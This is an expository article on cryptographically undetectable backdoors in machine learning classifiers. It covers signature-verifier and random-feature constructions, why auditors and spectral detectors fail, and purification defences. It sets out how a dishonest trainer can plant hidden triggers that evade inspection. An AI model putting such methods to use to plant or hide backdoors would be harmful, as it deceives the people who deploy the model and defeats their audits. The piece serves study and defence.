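# Undetectable backdoors in machine learning models and the limits of purification without detection

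## Backdoors, undetectability and blind purification

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that lets whoever holds a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. Researchers have been planting backdoors in neural networks, and building tools to find them, since about 2017, at first mostly by trial and error. Cryptographers then took up the problem. In their first result, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

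"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses the running example of a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or denies the loan. The bank tests it on held-out records and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has also built in a backdoor that lets a tiny edit to any application, such as to the lowest-order bits of the requested amount, change the output to an approval. Finding the right edit requires a secret that only Snoogle has. Snoogle can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would have turned down.

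### A backdoor as a pair of algorithms

It is hard to say what a backdoor is by pointing at a single finished model, since every classifier makes some mistakes and some of them lie close to ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues instead define a backdoor by how the model came about. They start from an honest training algorithm, *Train*, which draws labelled examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier $h$ with outputs $-1$ and $+1$. A backdoor is then a pair of efficient algorithms:

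- *Backdoor* draws examples from the same distribution and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret string, the backdoor key.
- *Activate* takes an input $x$ and the backdoor key, and returns an input $x'$ within a fixed distance $\gamma$ of $x$ such that $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$.

The small change from $x$ to $x'$ is called the activation, and $x'$ is called a triggering input. "Efficient" means running in time polynomial in a security parameter $n$, which the attacker can increase for more secrecy, like the length of an encryption key. If the model outputs a number between $-1$ and $1$, *Activate* also takes a target, and the output on $x'$ must be close to that target.

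The definition so far does not require the backdoor to be hidden. A classifier that approves every application for an amount ending in 37 cents has a backdoor in this sense, even though a clerk might notice it within a week. Secrecy requires a further condition, which compares what *Backdoor* returns with what *Train* would have returned.

The bank's accuracy test is a weak form of that comparison because it draws records at random, and a random record almost never triggers the backdoor. If triggering inputs make up a fraction $p$ of the distribution, a test on $N$ records includes one with probability at most $Np$. With $p = 2^{-100}$ and a billion records, that is less than one chance in $10^{21}$. Snoogle loses nothing by making $p$ so small, because its customers buy triggering inputs instead of finding them by chance. Testing random small edits to a given record is no more likely to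 reveal the backdoor if triggering inputs are equally rare among the record's neighbours.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a referee flips a coin in secret, runs *Train* on heads and *Backdoor* on tails, and gives the resulting model to an auditor without the key. The auditor runs whatever tests they like and then answers "honest" or "backdoored". Write $A = 1$ for the answer "backdoored". The auditor's advantage is

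$$\left| \Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] \right|,$$

the gap between how often they raise the alarm on honest models and how often they raise it on backdoored ones. An auditor who guesses has advantage zero. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$.

"Every efficient auditor" includes detectors that nobody has invented yet, so this claim is far stronger than the usual one in the experimental literature, where a backdoor counts as stealthy if it evades the detectors published so far.

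The strength of the guarantee also depends on what the auditor can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient auditor can detect it by choosing inputs and looking at the model's outputs. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* illustrates this case with a buyer who has no machine learning staff, hands over data and then tries out the product. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient auditor can detect it even with access to the architecture and every weight. This case fits a buyer who specifies the network and the training procedure, lacks only the computing power, and examines the result closely. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues build from digital signatures are black-box undetectable, but someone who inspects the model's internals may well notice the extra components.

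Both definitions limit the auditor's computing time. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes that limit. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, weights included, goes to zero as the models grow. This distance equals the largest advantage any test could have in telling the two apart, however long it ran.

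This is stronger than white-box undetectability in that the distance has to vanish, but weaker in that it need not be negligible, and in their construction it isn't. If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, a simple test on the overall size of that layer's weights has an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, and no test does much better. With hundredfold compression, the advantage is about a tenth, ignoring constants, which is small for an auditor judging a single model but very large by cryptographic standards.

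Statistical undetectability also means that honest models nearly always contain the same weakness as backdoored ones, because the two distributions nearly coincide. Here, the weakness is that some pairs of different inputs produce almost identical outputs. An auditor with unlimited time could find such a pair by brute force but would learn almost nothing about the seller, since honest models have them too. A dishonest trainer has the advantage of already knowing such a pair.

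All of these definitions need a clean baseline, and for large pretrained models it is not obvious what that should be. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) constructs one by adding carefully calibrated random noise to the weights of a benign model and using the resulting models as the clean reference. The argument is that any sound detector would have to pass all of these models. That seems right, but an auditor could still reject any model with this kind of noise in its weights, if they were willing to reject some harmless models too.

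### What the proofs rest on

Apart from its statistical bounds, the theory depends on cryptographic hardness assumptions, which state that no efficient algorithm solves a particular problem with more than negligible probability. The most general one in use is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Others concern specific problems, often about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One lattice problem is to decide whether the shortest distance between two distinct grid points is below a given length or exceeds it by some polynomial factor. Cryptographers have built encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on lattice problems, so people have tried hard to break them, but nobody has proved that they are hard.

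A security proof connects the assumption to the claim by a reduction. It shows how to turn any efficient auditor that could tell Snoogle's backdoored models from honest ones into an efficient program for solving the hard problem. If no such program exists, neither does the auditor. Such proofs are "only as good as the assumptions they are based on" (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2015, *Cryptographic Assumptions*).

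A second limit is that the theorems describe what happens as $n$ grows, but do not quantify how hard it is to detect a backdoor in a network of a given size. Working out how many years of computing it would take to expose a particular backdoor requires a separate estimate of how hard the underlying problem is at that size.

### Selling activations without giving away the trick

Snoogle would also like to prevent a customer who has bought a cleaned profile from comparing it with the original, working out the method and selling the same service. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggering inputs does not help anyone who lacks the key make new ones.

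The formal definition of non-replicability compares two attackers, neither of whom has the key. The first gets only the model. The second can also request triggering versions of polynomially many inputs, choosing each input based on earlier answers. Both then try to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, but the second attacker may not reuse a triggering input it has received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker of the second kind, some attacker with only the model does as well, up to a negligible difference.

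The comparison is needed because a model may have ordinary weaknesses that anyone can find. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, uses a simpler condition, that it is hard to find any such pair without the key. A model with ordinary weaknesses cannot meet this condition, however well Snoogle guards the key.

A backdoor that is hard to detect is not necessarily hard to replicate. The white-box undetectable backdoors of 2022 are easy to replicate because activation adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after activation can recover the vector. Replicability also matters to defenders, because a bank that has seized a hundred applications that trigger a non-replicable backdoor cannot make new ones to test a repair.

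The attacks above assume an attacker who controls the training run, or at least its random numbers, or who writes the weights directly. An attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to someone else's training data is much weaker. Kaneko (2026) proves this with a short argument in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Training on poisoned labels installs a backdoor only by learning from those labels which inputs are triggering ones. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. Kaneko assumes that the defender can obtain representative triggering inputs, which may be the hard part. The theorem covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists or removing it.

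### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Honestly trained networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the model gets wrong. This weakness closely resembles a backdoor, and researchers have found it in many kinds of classifiers.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues explain why one should expect them. Take inputs made of $n$ independent random bits and a classifier that is wrong on 1% of them. By an inequality due to Talagrand, the share of inputs that lie within $b$ bit-flips of some mistake is at least

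$$1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{0.01}.$$

For $n = 10{,}000$ and $b = 300$ this comes to almost 99%. So on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ flips are enough to move nearly any input to an error, even if no one designed the model to fail this way.

A planted backdoor can be activated with far fewer bit flips, $n^{\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$ or even a fixed power of $\log n$, and activation works on every input instead of most. This comparison is limited because Talagrand's inequality shows only that about $\sqrt{n}$ flips suffice, and a particular classifier may make mistakes after far fewer. Real loan applications are also not independent random bits.

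The other differences that Goldwasser and colleagues list seem more important. Anyone can search for adversarial examples, but activating the backdoor requires the key. Using a training method that provably yields models free of adversarial examples does not help either. Snoogle can produce a backdoored model in which every input has a neighbour that triggers the backdoor, and no efficient test can distinguish this model from one the robust method produced. This is a serious obstacle to certifying a finished model as robust. Even a proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data does not rule out a backdoor if Snoogle chose the random numbers.

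However, Bogdanov and colleagues report that in one of the 2022 white-box constructions, an efficient attacker without the key can outdo the person who holds it, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The proof that this backdoor is hidden still stands, but there is no guarantee that the key gives its owner a power that others don't have.

### Detecting, or cleaning without looking

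A bank that distrusts Snoogle can check the model for a backdoor and reject it if it finds one, but this fails by definition against an undetectable backdoor. In some cases the bank could demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the training correctly, using randomness the bank supplied. That could work when Snoogle provides only computing power, but it is much harder to arrange when the bank is also paying for Snoogle's expertise and couldn't have specified the training itself.

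The remaining option is blind purification, which means treating every purchased model as suspect and applying an operation meant to disable any backdoor, without first testing for one. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compared this to hand sanitizer, which you can use without knowing whether your hands are dirty. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) borrows the comparison, crediting Zamir, and proves that for certain kinds of task, backdoors can be removed without first being detected.

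Purification can work even when a backdoor is undetectable. Undetectability means that backdoored and clean models can't be told apart, and purification doesn't require telling them apart. Similarly, washing has to remove germs when they are present and do no harm when they aren't, and soap does both because germs and skin react to it differently. A purifier that cannot recognise a backdoor needs some other difference to work with. In the 2024 results, this difference comes from the task. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true labels follow a fairly simple pattern, and they assume nothing about the suspect model that the defender cannot check. The purifier must also require fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could discard Snoogle's model and start again.

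Two obvious ways to purify the model are to train it for a few more rounds on the bank's own data and to add random noise to each application before the model classifies it. Goldwasser and colleagues examined both in 2022 and found that a seller who anticipates them can often get around them. Three questions remain. The first is what undetectability implies for a purifier whose user cannot check for the backdoor afterwards. The second is which operations provably disable which backdoors, how much accuracy the model loses, and how much computation the operations need. The third is how close attacks on real networks come to the constructions in the proofs, because a defence that fails against the worst case in theory may still be good enough against the backdoors that people can build.

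## Backdoors unlocked by a digital signature

The crudest way for Snoogle to build its backdoor is to write a password into the model. If the low-order bits of an application contain the password, the model returns the answer specified by the next bit. Otherwise, it classifies the application as usual. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) points out two flaws in this idea. Anyone who reads the model can see that it has a backdoor, and can also see the password, which works on every application. A digital signature fixes the second flaw, because the model can verify a signature without containing the secret key needed to create one.

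### Digital signatures

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Key generation produces a secret signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a public verification key $\mathsf{vk}$. Signing takes $\mathsf{sk}$ and a message $m$ and returns a signature $\sigma$, which is a string of bits. Verification takes $\mathsf{vk}$, a message and a purported signature, and accepts or rejects. Software companies sign their updates this way, so any computer can check an update against the published key, but only the company can sign one.

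In the security game for signatures, a forger receives $\mathsf{vk}$ and can request signatures on polynomially many messages of their choice. The forger wins by producing a pair $(m^*, \sigma^*)$ that verification accepts and that did not come from one of these requests. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger wins with only negligible probability. "Strongly" means that even a new signature on a message that was already signed counts as a forgery.

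Goldwasser and two colleagues developed the first digital signature scheme with a rigorous security proof in 1988, according to Quanta Magazine. Later work showed that strongly unforgeable schemes exist if one-way functions exist, so a backdoor built on signatures doesn't require assuming that lattice problems, or any other specific problem, are hard.

### A warm-up with checksums

Before bringing in signatures, Goldwasser and colleagues build a simpler backdoor from a checksum. Take a network $N$ whose inputs have $d$ coordinates, and split the coordinates into $n$ groups $I_1, \dots, I_n$, with $n$ much smaller than $d$ (they suggest something like 2048). For each group, Snoogle tosses a coin to choose a secret bit $v_i$. Let $s(x_j)$ be 1 if the coordinate $x_j$ is non-negative and 0 if it is negative. The input passes the checksum if

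$$\bigoplus_{j \in I_i} s(x_j) = v_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, n,$$

where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2. In words, whether each group has an odd or an even number of non-negative coordinates must match the secret bit for that group.

The new network $N'$ runs $N$ and the checksum side by side. A selector at the end returns $N(x)$ if the checksum fails and the sign of one designated coordinate, $x_{\text{out}}$, if it passes. A neural network can do all of this because simple threshold units can act as logic gates. For example, a unit that adds two bits and fires when the sum reaches 2 computes AND, and similar units compute OR and NOT.

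A given input matches each secret bit with probability one half, so it passes by chance with probability $2^{-n}$. To make it pass, Snoogle flips the sign of one coordinate in every group that has the wrong parity. For example, if three groups have secret bits 1, 0 and 0 and the input has parities 1, 1 and 0, Snoogle only needs to flip one sign in the second group. This takes at most $n$ flips, or $n+1$ counting $x_{\text{out}}$, and no coordinate changes in magnitude.

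The checksum alone is enough to hide the backdoor from an auditor who can only query the network. Each failed query rules out at most one of the $2^n$ possible strings of secret bits, so $q$ queries find a passing input with probability at most $q/2^n$. This bound requires no cryptographic assumption and holds however much the auditor computes between queries.

An auditor who can read the network's weights can find the parity units and the secret bits, and so can both detect the backdoor and use it. Someone who never sees the weights can still learn to trigger the backdoor from examples of triggering inputs. All such inputs satisfy the same $n$ linear equations modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination on somewhat more than $d$ sufficiently varied examples recovers the equations, including which coordinates belong to which group. Someone who already knows the groups needs only one example.

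### Replacing the checksum with a signature

For the signature version, take inputs of $d$ bits and write each one as $x = (w, y, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is a block of $n$ bits, as long as a signature, $y$ is a single bit and $w$ is everything else. Snoogle generates a key pair, puts $\mathsf{vk}$ into the model and keeps $\mathsf{sk}$ as the backdoor key. Given any trained model $h$, the backdoored model is

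$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \mathsf{Verify}(\mathsf{vk}, (w, y), \sigma) \text{ accepts,} \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To activate the backdoor, Snoogle sets $y$ to 0 for an output of $+1$ or to 1 for an output of $-1$, signs $w$ together with $y$, and overwrites the $\sigma$ block with the signature. The signature passes verification, and the model returns the chosen output. At most $n+1$ bits change, so the new input is within a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{n+1}$ of the original. If the inputs are real numbers, the sign of a coordinate can encode each bit. Snoogle doesn't have to retrain $h$ or even see its training data.

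The backdoor needs $n+1$ input bits that can change without anyone noticing. Common signatures are several hundred bits long, far more than the last few digits of a loan amount can hold. A bank that classifies five short fields would therefore be a poor target for this attack, but a photograph or a scanned document has plenty of room. In theory, the signature can be much shorter than the input, as short as a fixed power of $\log d$ bits. But with signatures that short, an auditor whose running time is polynomial in $d$ has more than polynomial time in $n$, so the scheme has to resist forgers with more running time than the usual definition allows.

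Snoogle signs $w$, which ties the signature to one application. If a customer copies the signature onto a friend's application, $w$ is different and verification fails. Some later versions lose this property. In the sketch by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, the last few coordinates hold both the message and its signature, so anyone who sees one triggering input can copy those coordinates onto any other input to trigger the backdoor. The sketch still meets the condition in their lecture notes, which covers only attackers who have the model but no triggering inputs.

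*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) repeats the 2022 non-replicability proof, but its image classifier seems to have the same gap. The signed message is text chosen by the attacker plus the image's true label, and the verifier never compares it with the rest of the image, so someone could apparently copy the stamped pixel bits from one picture to another.

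### Why queries don't reveal the backdoor

The models $h$ and $\tilde h$ give the same answer on every input that does not carry a valid signature. Suppose that an auditor who can only make queries nevertheless tells them apart with advantage $\delta$. A forger could exploit this auditor as follows:

- Train $h$ honestly and attach the verifier, which requires only $\mathsf{vk}$.
- Let the auditor query the combined model.
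- Check every query with $\mathsf{vk}$, and stop as soon as one carries a valid signature.

Until that happens, the auditor sees exactly the answers $h$ would have given, so it must happen with probability at least $\delta$. When it does, the forger has a valid signature without having requested any. Since efficient forgers succeed only with negligible probability, $\delta$ is negligible.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that even an auditor with a full description of $\tilde h$ cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from $h$, because such an input would contain a forged signature. The checksum backdoor does not have this guarantee. The signature backdoor therefore barely reduces accuracy. If a noticeable share of the bank's records happened to carry valid signatures, anyone could forge one by drawing records at random.

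### Why buying triggering inputs doesn't help

Suppose a competitor buys cleaned profiles from Snoogle, choosing each application after seeing the earlier results, and hopes to produce a new cleaned profile. The competitor also has the model and so knows $\mathsf{vk}$. Each purchase amounts to a request for a signature, which the definition of unforgeability already allows a forger to make. A new triggering input with a valid signature would therefore be a forgery.

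This step uses strong unforgeability. With a weaker scheme, the competitor might be able to turn a purchased signature into a different valid signature on the same application, which would count as a new triggering input.

Non-replicability also requires that the purchases do not help the competitor exploit ordinary weaknesses of $h$. To show this, Goldwasser and colleagues describe an attacker who buys nothing and instead generates a fresh key pair, swaps the new verification key into a copy of the model, and runs the competitor's method on the copy. Whenever the method calls for a purchase, the attacker signs the application with the new signing key. The method works equally well on the copy because the new keys come from the same distribution as Snoogle's. If neither input in the resulting pair carries a valid signature, the difference between their classifications comes from $h$ itself,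 so the pair also works against the original model.

The formal definition has a small gap. It bars the competitor from using a purchased input as the second member of the pair, but not as the first. Read literally, it lets the competitor win by submitting a purchased input followed by the customer's original application. Barring purchased inputs from both positions fixes this, and the proof then works.

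### Reading the network

Someone who reads the weights can still find the verifier and its verification key $\mathsf{vk}$. The key lets them recognise triggering inputs but not make any.

In 2024, engineers found a backdoor of this kind in xz, a compression library used on many Linux systems. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that the malicious code extracts a command from a certificate that a client sends to the server and checks for a signature made with the attacker's private key. In an early analysis, which Patrakov (2024) shared with a security mailing list in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Filippo Valsorda wrote that the signature also covers the server's own host key. This serves the same purpose as signing $w$, because a command captured on one server should be useless on another. Investigators could read the code and work out what it did, but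 without the private key they could not send it a command.

Snoogle would prefer that nobody recognise the verifier inside the neural network, but a general-purpose verifier might need many layers, which could make it look odd. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by extending each signature with a transcript of the steps that verify it. The network then only has to check in parallel that each step follows from a few others, and combine the results with one large AND. This keeps the verifier's depth constant for any signature scheme, but it makes the signature longer, so more coordinates have to change in each triggering input.

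They get a more natural-looking network from a particular lattice-based scheme, by Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert. A message $m$ of $k$ bits and a signature $\sigma$ of $n$ bits form a valid pair if

$$m^{\top} A_i\, \sigma \equiv t_i \pmod q \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, r,$$

where the matrices $A_i$ and the numbers $t_i$ belong to the verification key. Linear equations like these are easy to solve if the unknowns can be any numbers modulo $q$. They are believed to be hard when every unknown must be 0 or 1, and the signing key contains extra information about the matrices that makes such solutions easy to find.

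Four layers are enough to check the equations:

1. Threshold units multiply every bit of the message by every bit of the signature.
2. Each of $r$ units takes a weighted sum of these products, subtracts $t_i$ to get a number $z$, and outputs $\sin(\pi z/q)$, which is zero exactly when $q$ divides $z$.
3. Threshold units output 1 for values close enough to zero and 0 for the rest.
4. A final unit computes the AND of the results.

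The third layer also accepts signatures that solve the equations only approximately. This is safe because, for a suitable tolerance, forging an approximate solution is as infeasible as forging an exact one.

When Snoogle adds this verifier to a classifier with four or more layers, the classifier gets no deeper but may get much wider. If the message and signature are 1,000 bits each, the first layer needs a million units.

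Goldwasser and colleagues thought that these networks would look more natural than an arbitrary verifier, but they could not make that idea precise or prove that the circuit is undetectable to someone with the weights. Finding sine units would presumably be enough to make the bank suspicious if it had ordered a network without any. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues later achieved both for training procedures that end by obfuscating the network.

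Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* offers some informal evidence of how hard it is to recognise an unfamiliar circuit. It describes a puzzle for which the trading firm published a hand-designed network with all its weights. The network returned 0 on almost every input, and its designers weren't sure anyone could solve the puzzle. Solvers did eventually recognise a hash function in the network, but they knew there was something to find, whereas a bank examining a large trained classifier doesn't know that.

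### Cutting the circuit out

If the bank does recognise the verifier, it can disable the backdoor without the signing key by fixing the verifier's output to "reject", so that the selector always passes on the answer from $h$. This leaves exactly the classifier that Snoogle started from, with no loss of accuracy and no retraining. The fix would be especially easy in Ngo and colleagues' design, where the verifier is a separate block beside the classifier.

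Ordinary fine-tuning is a poor substitute because the signature verifier's output stays constant on the bank's data, so gradient descent has no error to correct there. Training a new model on the old model's answers does not carry over the verifier circuit, but it takes more compute.

The bank can also leave the model alone and destroy the signature. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest overwriting the last coordinates of every input with zeros or random bits before classifying it. This is a blind purification, and it loses only the information in those coordinates. But it works only if the bank knows where the signature goes. Snoogle chooses the positions and can scatter them across the input. It can also use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives if the bank overwrites a few of them.

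The bank needs blind purification against the signature backdoor in two situations. In the first, it has the weights but fails to recognise the verifier among them. In the second, it can only query the model, perhaps because the model runs on someone else's servers, so it cannot remove the verifier or make any other repair that edits the weights. It can still use the purifiers that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2024, which work from the model's answers alone.

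## Backdoors hidden in the random weights of shallow networks

Anyone who opens a signature-backdoored model can find a verifier that an honest model would not contain. Goldwasser and colleagues' other 2022 construction adds no components. Snoogle runs the training algorithm the bank requested on the bank's data, and tampers only with the random numbers it draws. This backdoor is white-box undetectable if certain lattice problems are hard.

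### Learning over random features

The construction applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then keeps fixed. Each hidden unit turns the input into one number, called a random feature. The output layer multiplies each feature by a trained weight, adds up the results and returns the sign of the total. Training therefore only requires finding a good linear classifier, which is fast and well understood.

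A popular method of this kind is Random Fourier Features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, feature number $i$ is

$$\varphi_i(x) = \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr).$$

Here $g_i$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is its inner product with the input, and $b_i$ is a random phase between 0 and 1. With $m$ features and output weights $w_i$, the classifier is

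$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, \varphi_i(x)\Bigr).$$

Random cosines are useful because their products measure how similar two inputs are. The average of $\varphi_i(x)\varphi_i(y)$ over the random draws is $\frac{1}{2}e^{-2\pi^2\|x-y\|^2}$. The exponential, known as a Gaussian kernel, is close to 1 when $x$ and $y$ are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart. A linear classifier on enough random features can therefore classify a new input by its similarity to the training examples.

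The backdoor works with any procedure for training the output weights, robust ones included.

### Gaussian pancakes

The random numbers that Snoogle substitutes come from a problem related to Learning With Errors, which underlies much of post-quantum cryptography. In Learning With Errors, the task is to solve a system of linear equations modulo $q$ in which every right-hand side is slightly off. Gaussian elimination would solve the system if there were no errors, but cryptographers know of no efficient method that works with them.

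Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, moved the problem from whole numbers to real ones. Fix a secret vector $u$ of length 1 in $k$ dimensions and a number $\gamma$. Each sample consists of a standard Gaussian vector $y$ and the number

$$z = \gamma\langle y, u\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

where $e$ is a small Gaussian error. The task is to tell such samples from pairs in which $z$ is uniformly random and has nothing to do with $y$.

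Suppose we keep only the samples whose $z$ is close to $\tfrac12$, then discard $z$. Let $s = \gamma u$. For every remaining vector, $\langle y, s\rangle$ is close to a half-integer such as $0.5$, $-1.5$ or $7.5$. The vectors therefore lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to $s$, spaced $1/\gamma$ apart, and in all other directions they look like ordinary Gaussian vectors. Cryptographers call this distribution Gaussian pancakes. In two dimensions, the layers would appear as stripes on a scatter plot, but in hundreds of dimensions they are visible only to someone who already knows the direction of $s$.

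Snoogle also wants the activation to change few coordinates. It therefore draws pancakes in only $k = d^{1/c}$ dimensions, with $\gamma = 2\sqrt{k}$, where $c$ is a whole number it chooses. It picks $k$ of the $d$ input coordinates at random, then fills those positions of each weight vector with the pancake numbers and the other positions with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The backdoor key is $s$ padded with zeros in the other positions, and it has $d^{1/c}$ non-zero coordinates and length $2d^{1/(2c)}$. For $d = 4096$ and $c = 2$, the key has 64 non-zero coordinates and length $2\sqrt{64} = 16$.

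### Flipping every feature at once

To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds $s$ to the input. By construction, each weight vector satisfies

$$\langle g_i, s\rangle = n_i + \tfrac12 + \tau_i,$$

where $n_i$ is an integer and, except with negligible probability, the error $\tau_i$ is at most $d^{-t}$ for a constant $t$ that Snoogle chooses. Write $\theta_i = 2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)$ for the angle inside the cosine before activation. Afterwards, the feature is

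$$\begin{aligned}
\varphi_i(x+s) &= \cos(\theta_i + 2\pi\langle g_i, s\rangle)\\
&= \cos(\theta_i + 2\pi n_i + \pi + 2\pi\tau_i)\\
&= -\cos(\theta_i + 2\pi\tau_i).
\end{aligned}$$

The $n_i$ full turns leave the cosine unchanged, and the half turn reverses its sign. A cosine never changes faster than its angle, so $\varphi_i(x+s)$ differs from $-\varphi_i(x)$ by at most $2\pi|\tau_i|$.

Every feature flips in this way, so the weighted sum flips too. If the output weights form a vector of length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

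$$\sum_i w_i\varphi_i(x+s) = -\sum_i w_i\varphi_i(x) + E, \qquad |E| \le 2\pi\sqrt{m}\,d^{-t}.$$

Since $m$ is polynomial in $d$, Snoogle can choose $t$ large enough to make $E$ smaller than one over any given polynomial. Unless the original sum was very close to zero, the new sum has the opposite sign and $h(x+s) = -h(x)$.

The argument doesn't depend on the values of $x$ or the output weights, so the same vector works on every application, and Snoogle can choose it before seeing any data.

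In their lecture notes, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues centre the layers on integers instead of half-integers. Adding $s$ to an input then leaves every feature unchanged, so two quite different inputs receive the same output. The half-integer key can also produce such pairs, because adding it twice shifts the phase of every cosine by a whole number of turns.

### From an auditor to a lattice algorithm

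The proof that nobody can find this backdoor is a chain of reductions. Suppose some auditor can tell Snoogle's networks from honest ones, and take $m$ vectors in $k$ dimensions that are either all Gaussian or all pancakes with the same unknown secret. The auditor can be used to find out which:

1. Pad each vector to $d$ coordinates with fresh Gaussian numbers, using the same randomly chosen positions for all of them.
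2. Use the results as first-layer weights, draw the phases, and train the output layer on the bank's data.
3. Give the network to the auditor.

If the vectors were Gaussian, this produces exactly the networks that honest training would, and if they were pancakes, it produces exactly Snoogle's networks. The auditor can therefore tell pancakes from Gaussian vectors with the same advantage it has in telling Snoogle's networks from honest ones.

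Anyone who can recognise pancakes can solve the continuous version of Learning With Errors by keeping only the samples with $z$ near $\tfrac12$, as described above. This takes only polynomial time because, as Bruna and colleagues show, a window of width $\delta$ keeps at least a fraction $\delta/4$ of the samples.

The last link leads to lattices. Every lattice has a dual lattice, made up of the points whose inner product with each lattice point is an integer. Take a point $p = v + r$, where $v$ belongs to the dual lattice and $r$ is an unknown small offset. For a random lattice point $y$,

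$$\langle y, p\rangle = \langle y, v\rangle + \langle y, r\rangle \equiv \langle y, r\rangle \pmod 1,$$

because $\langle y, v\rangle$ is an integer. After some added noise, the pairs of $y$ and $\langle y, p\rangle$ modulo 1 are samples of the continuous problem, with the direction of $r$ as the secret. A solver for that problem thus helps to find $r$. Bruna and colleagues feed the answers into a quantum procedure that produces shorter and shorter lattice vectors. This works for every lattice, so an auditor who succeeds on randomly drawn networks would yield an algorithm for even the hardest lattices.

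Because one step is quantum, this proof must assume that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, removed that requirement with a direct classical reduction from ordinary Learning With Errors. They also showed that the problem stays hard for smaller $\gamma$ and sparser secrets, which allows smaller activations. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), pancakes are hard to recognise for $\gamma$ barely above $\log k$ if Learning With Errors takes close to exponential time to solve. The original reduction also holds for any number of samples, so making the network wider does not help the auditor.

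The small errors $\tau_i$ are essential. If the inner products were exact half-integers, an auditor could use LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, to look for whole-number combinations of the weight vectors that almost cancel. The inner product of such a combination with $s$ would be both tiny and a multiple of $\tfrac12$, so it would be exactly zero. Enough of these equations determine the direction of $s$. The errors prevent this because the combinations have large coefficients, which magnify the errors until the equations are useless.

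The example above is too small to be secure. With $d = 4096$ and $c = 2$, the proof relies on lattice problems in 64 dimensions, which an ordinary computer can solve. The auditor still has to find the right 64 coordinates, which may be difficult, but the proof does not cover that. Lattice encryption typically uses 500 dimensions or more. To change 512 coordinates with $c = 2$, Snoogle would need 262,144 inputs, the number of pixels in a 512 by 512 image, and the key would have a length of about 45.

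### Why spectral detectors fail

Many published detectors are spectral, meaning that they look for a direction in which some set of vectors varies unusually much or little. A spectral test on pancakes would compare the variance of the weights along $s$ with the value of 1 that honest weights have. Adapting a calculation by Bruna and colleagues to unit-variance weights, the difference is about

$$8\pi^2\gamma^2 e^{-2\pi^2\gamma^2}.$$

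For $\gamma = 16$ this is roughly $10^{-2190}$, and no network has enough hidden units to make such a small difference detectable. The variance barely changes because many thin layers, evenly spaced under a bell curve, have nearly the same spread as the bell curve.

The test works when $\gamma$ is small. Bruna and colleagues show that it takes time exponential in $\gamma^2$, so Snoogle cannot make the key arbitrarily short.

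They also prove that methods that only estimate averages over the distribution need more than polynomially many estimates. These methods include many familiar statistical tests, and the proof does not rely on any hardness assumption.

However, the backdoor is statistically detectable, and only limits on computation keep it hidden. When the errors are small, the total variation distance between even a single pancake vector and a Gaussian one exceeds one half, so an auditor with unlimited time could try every direction and find the layers.

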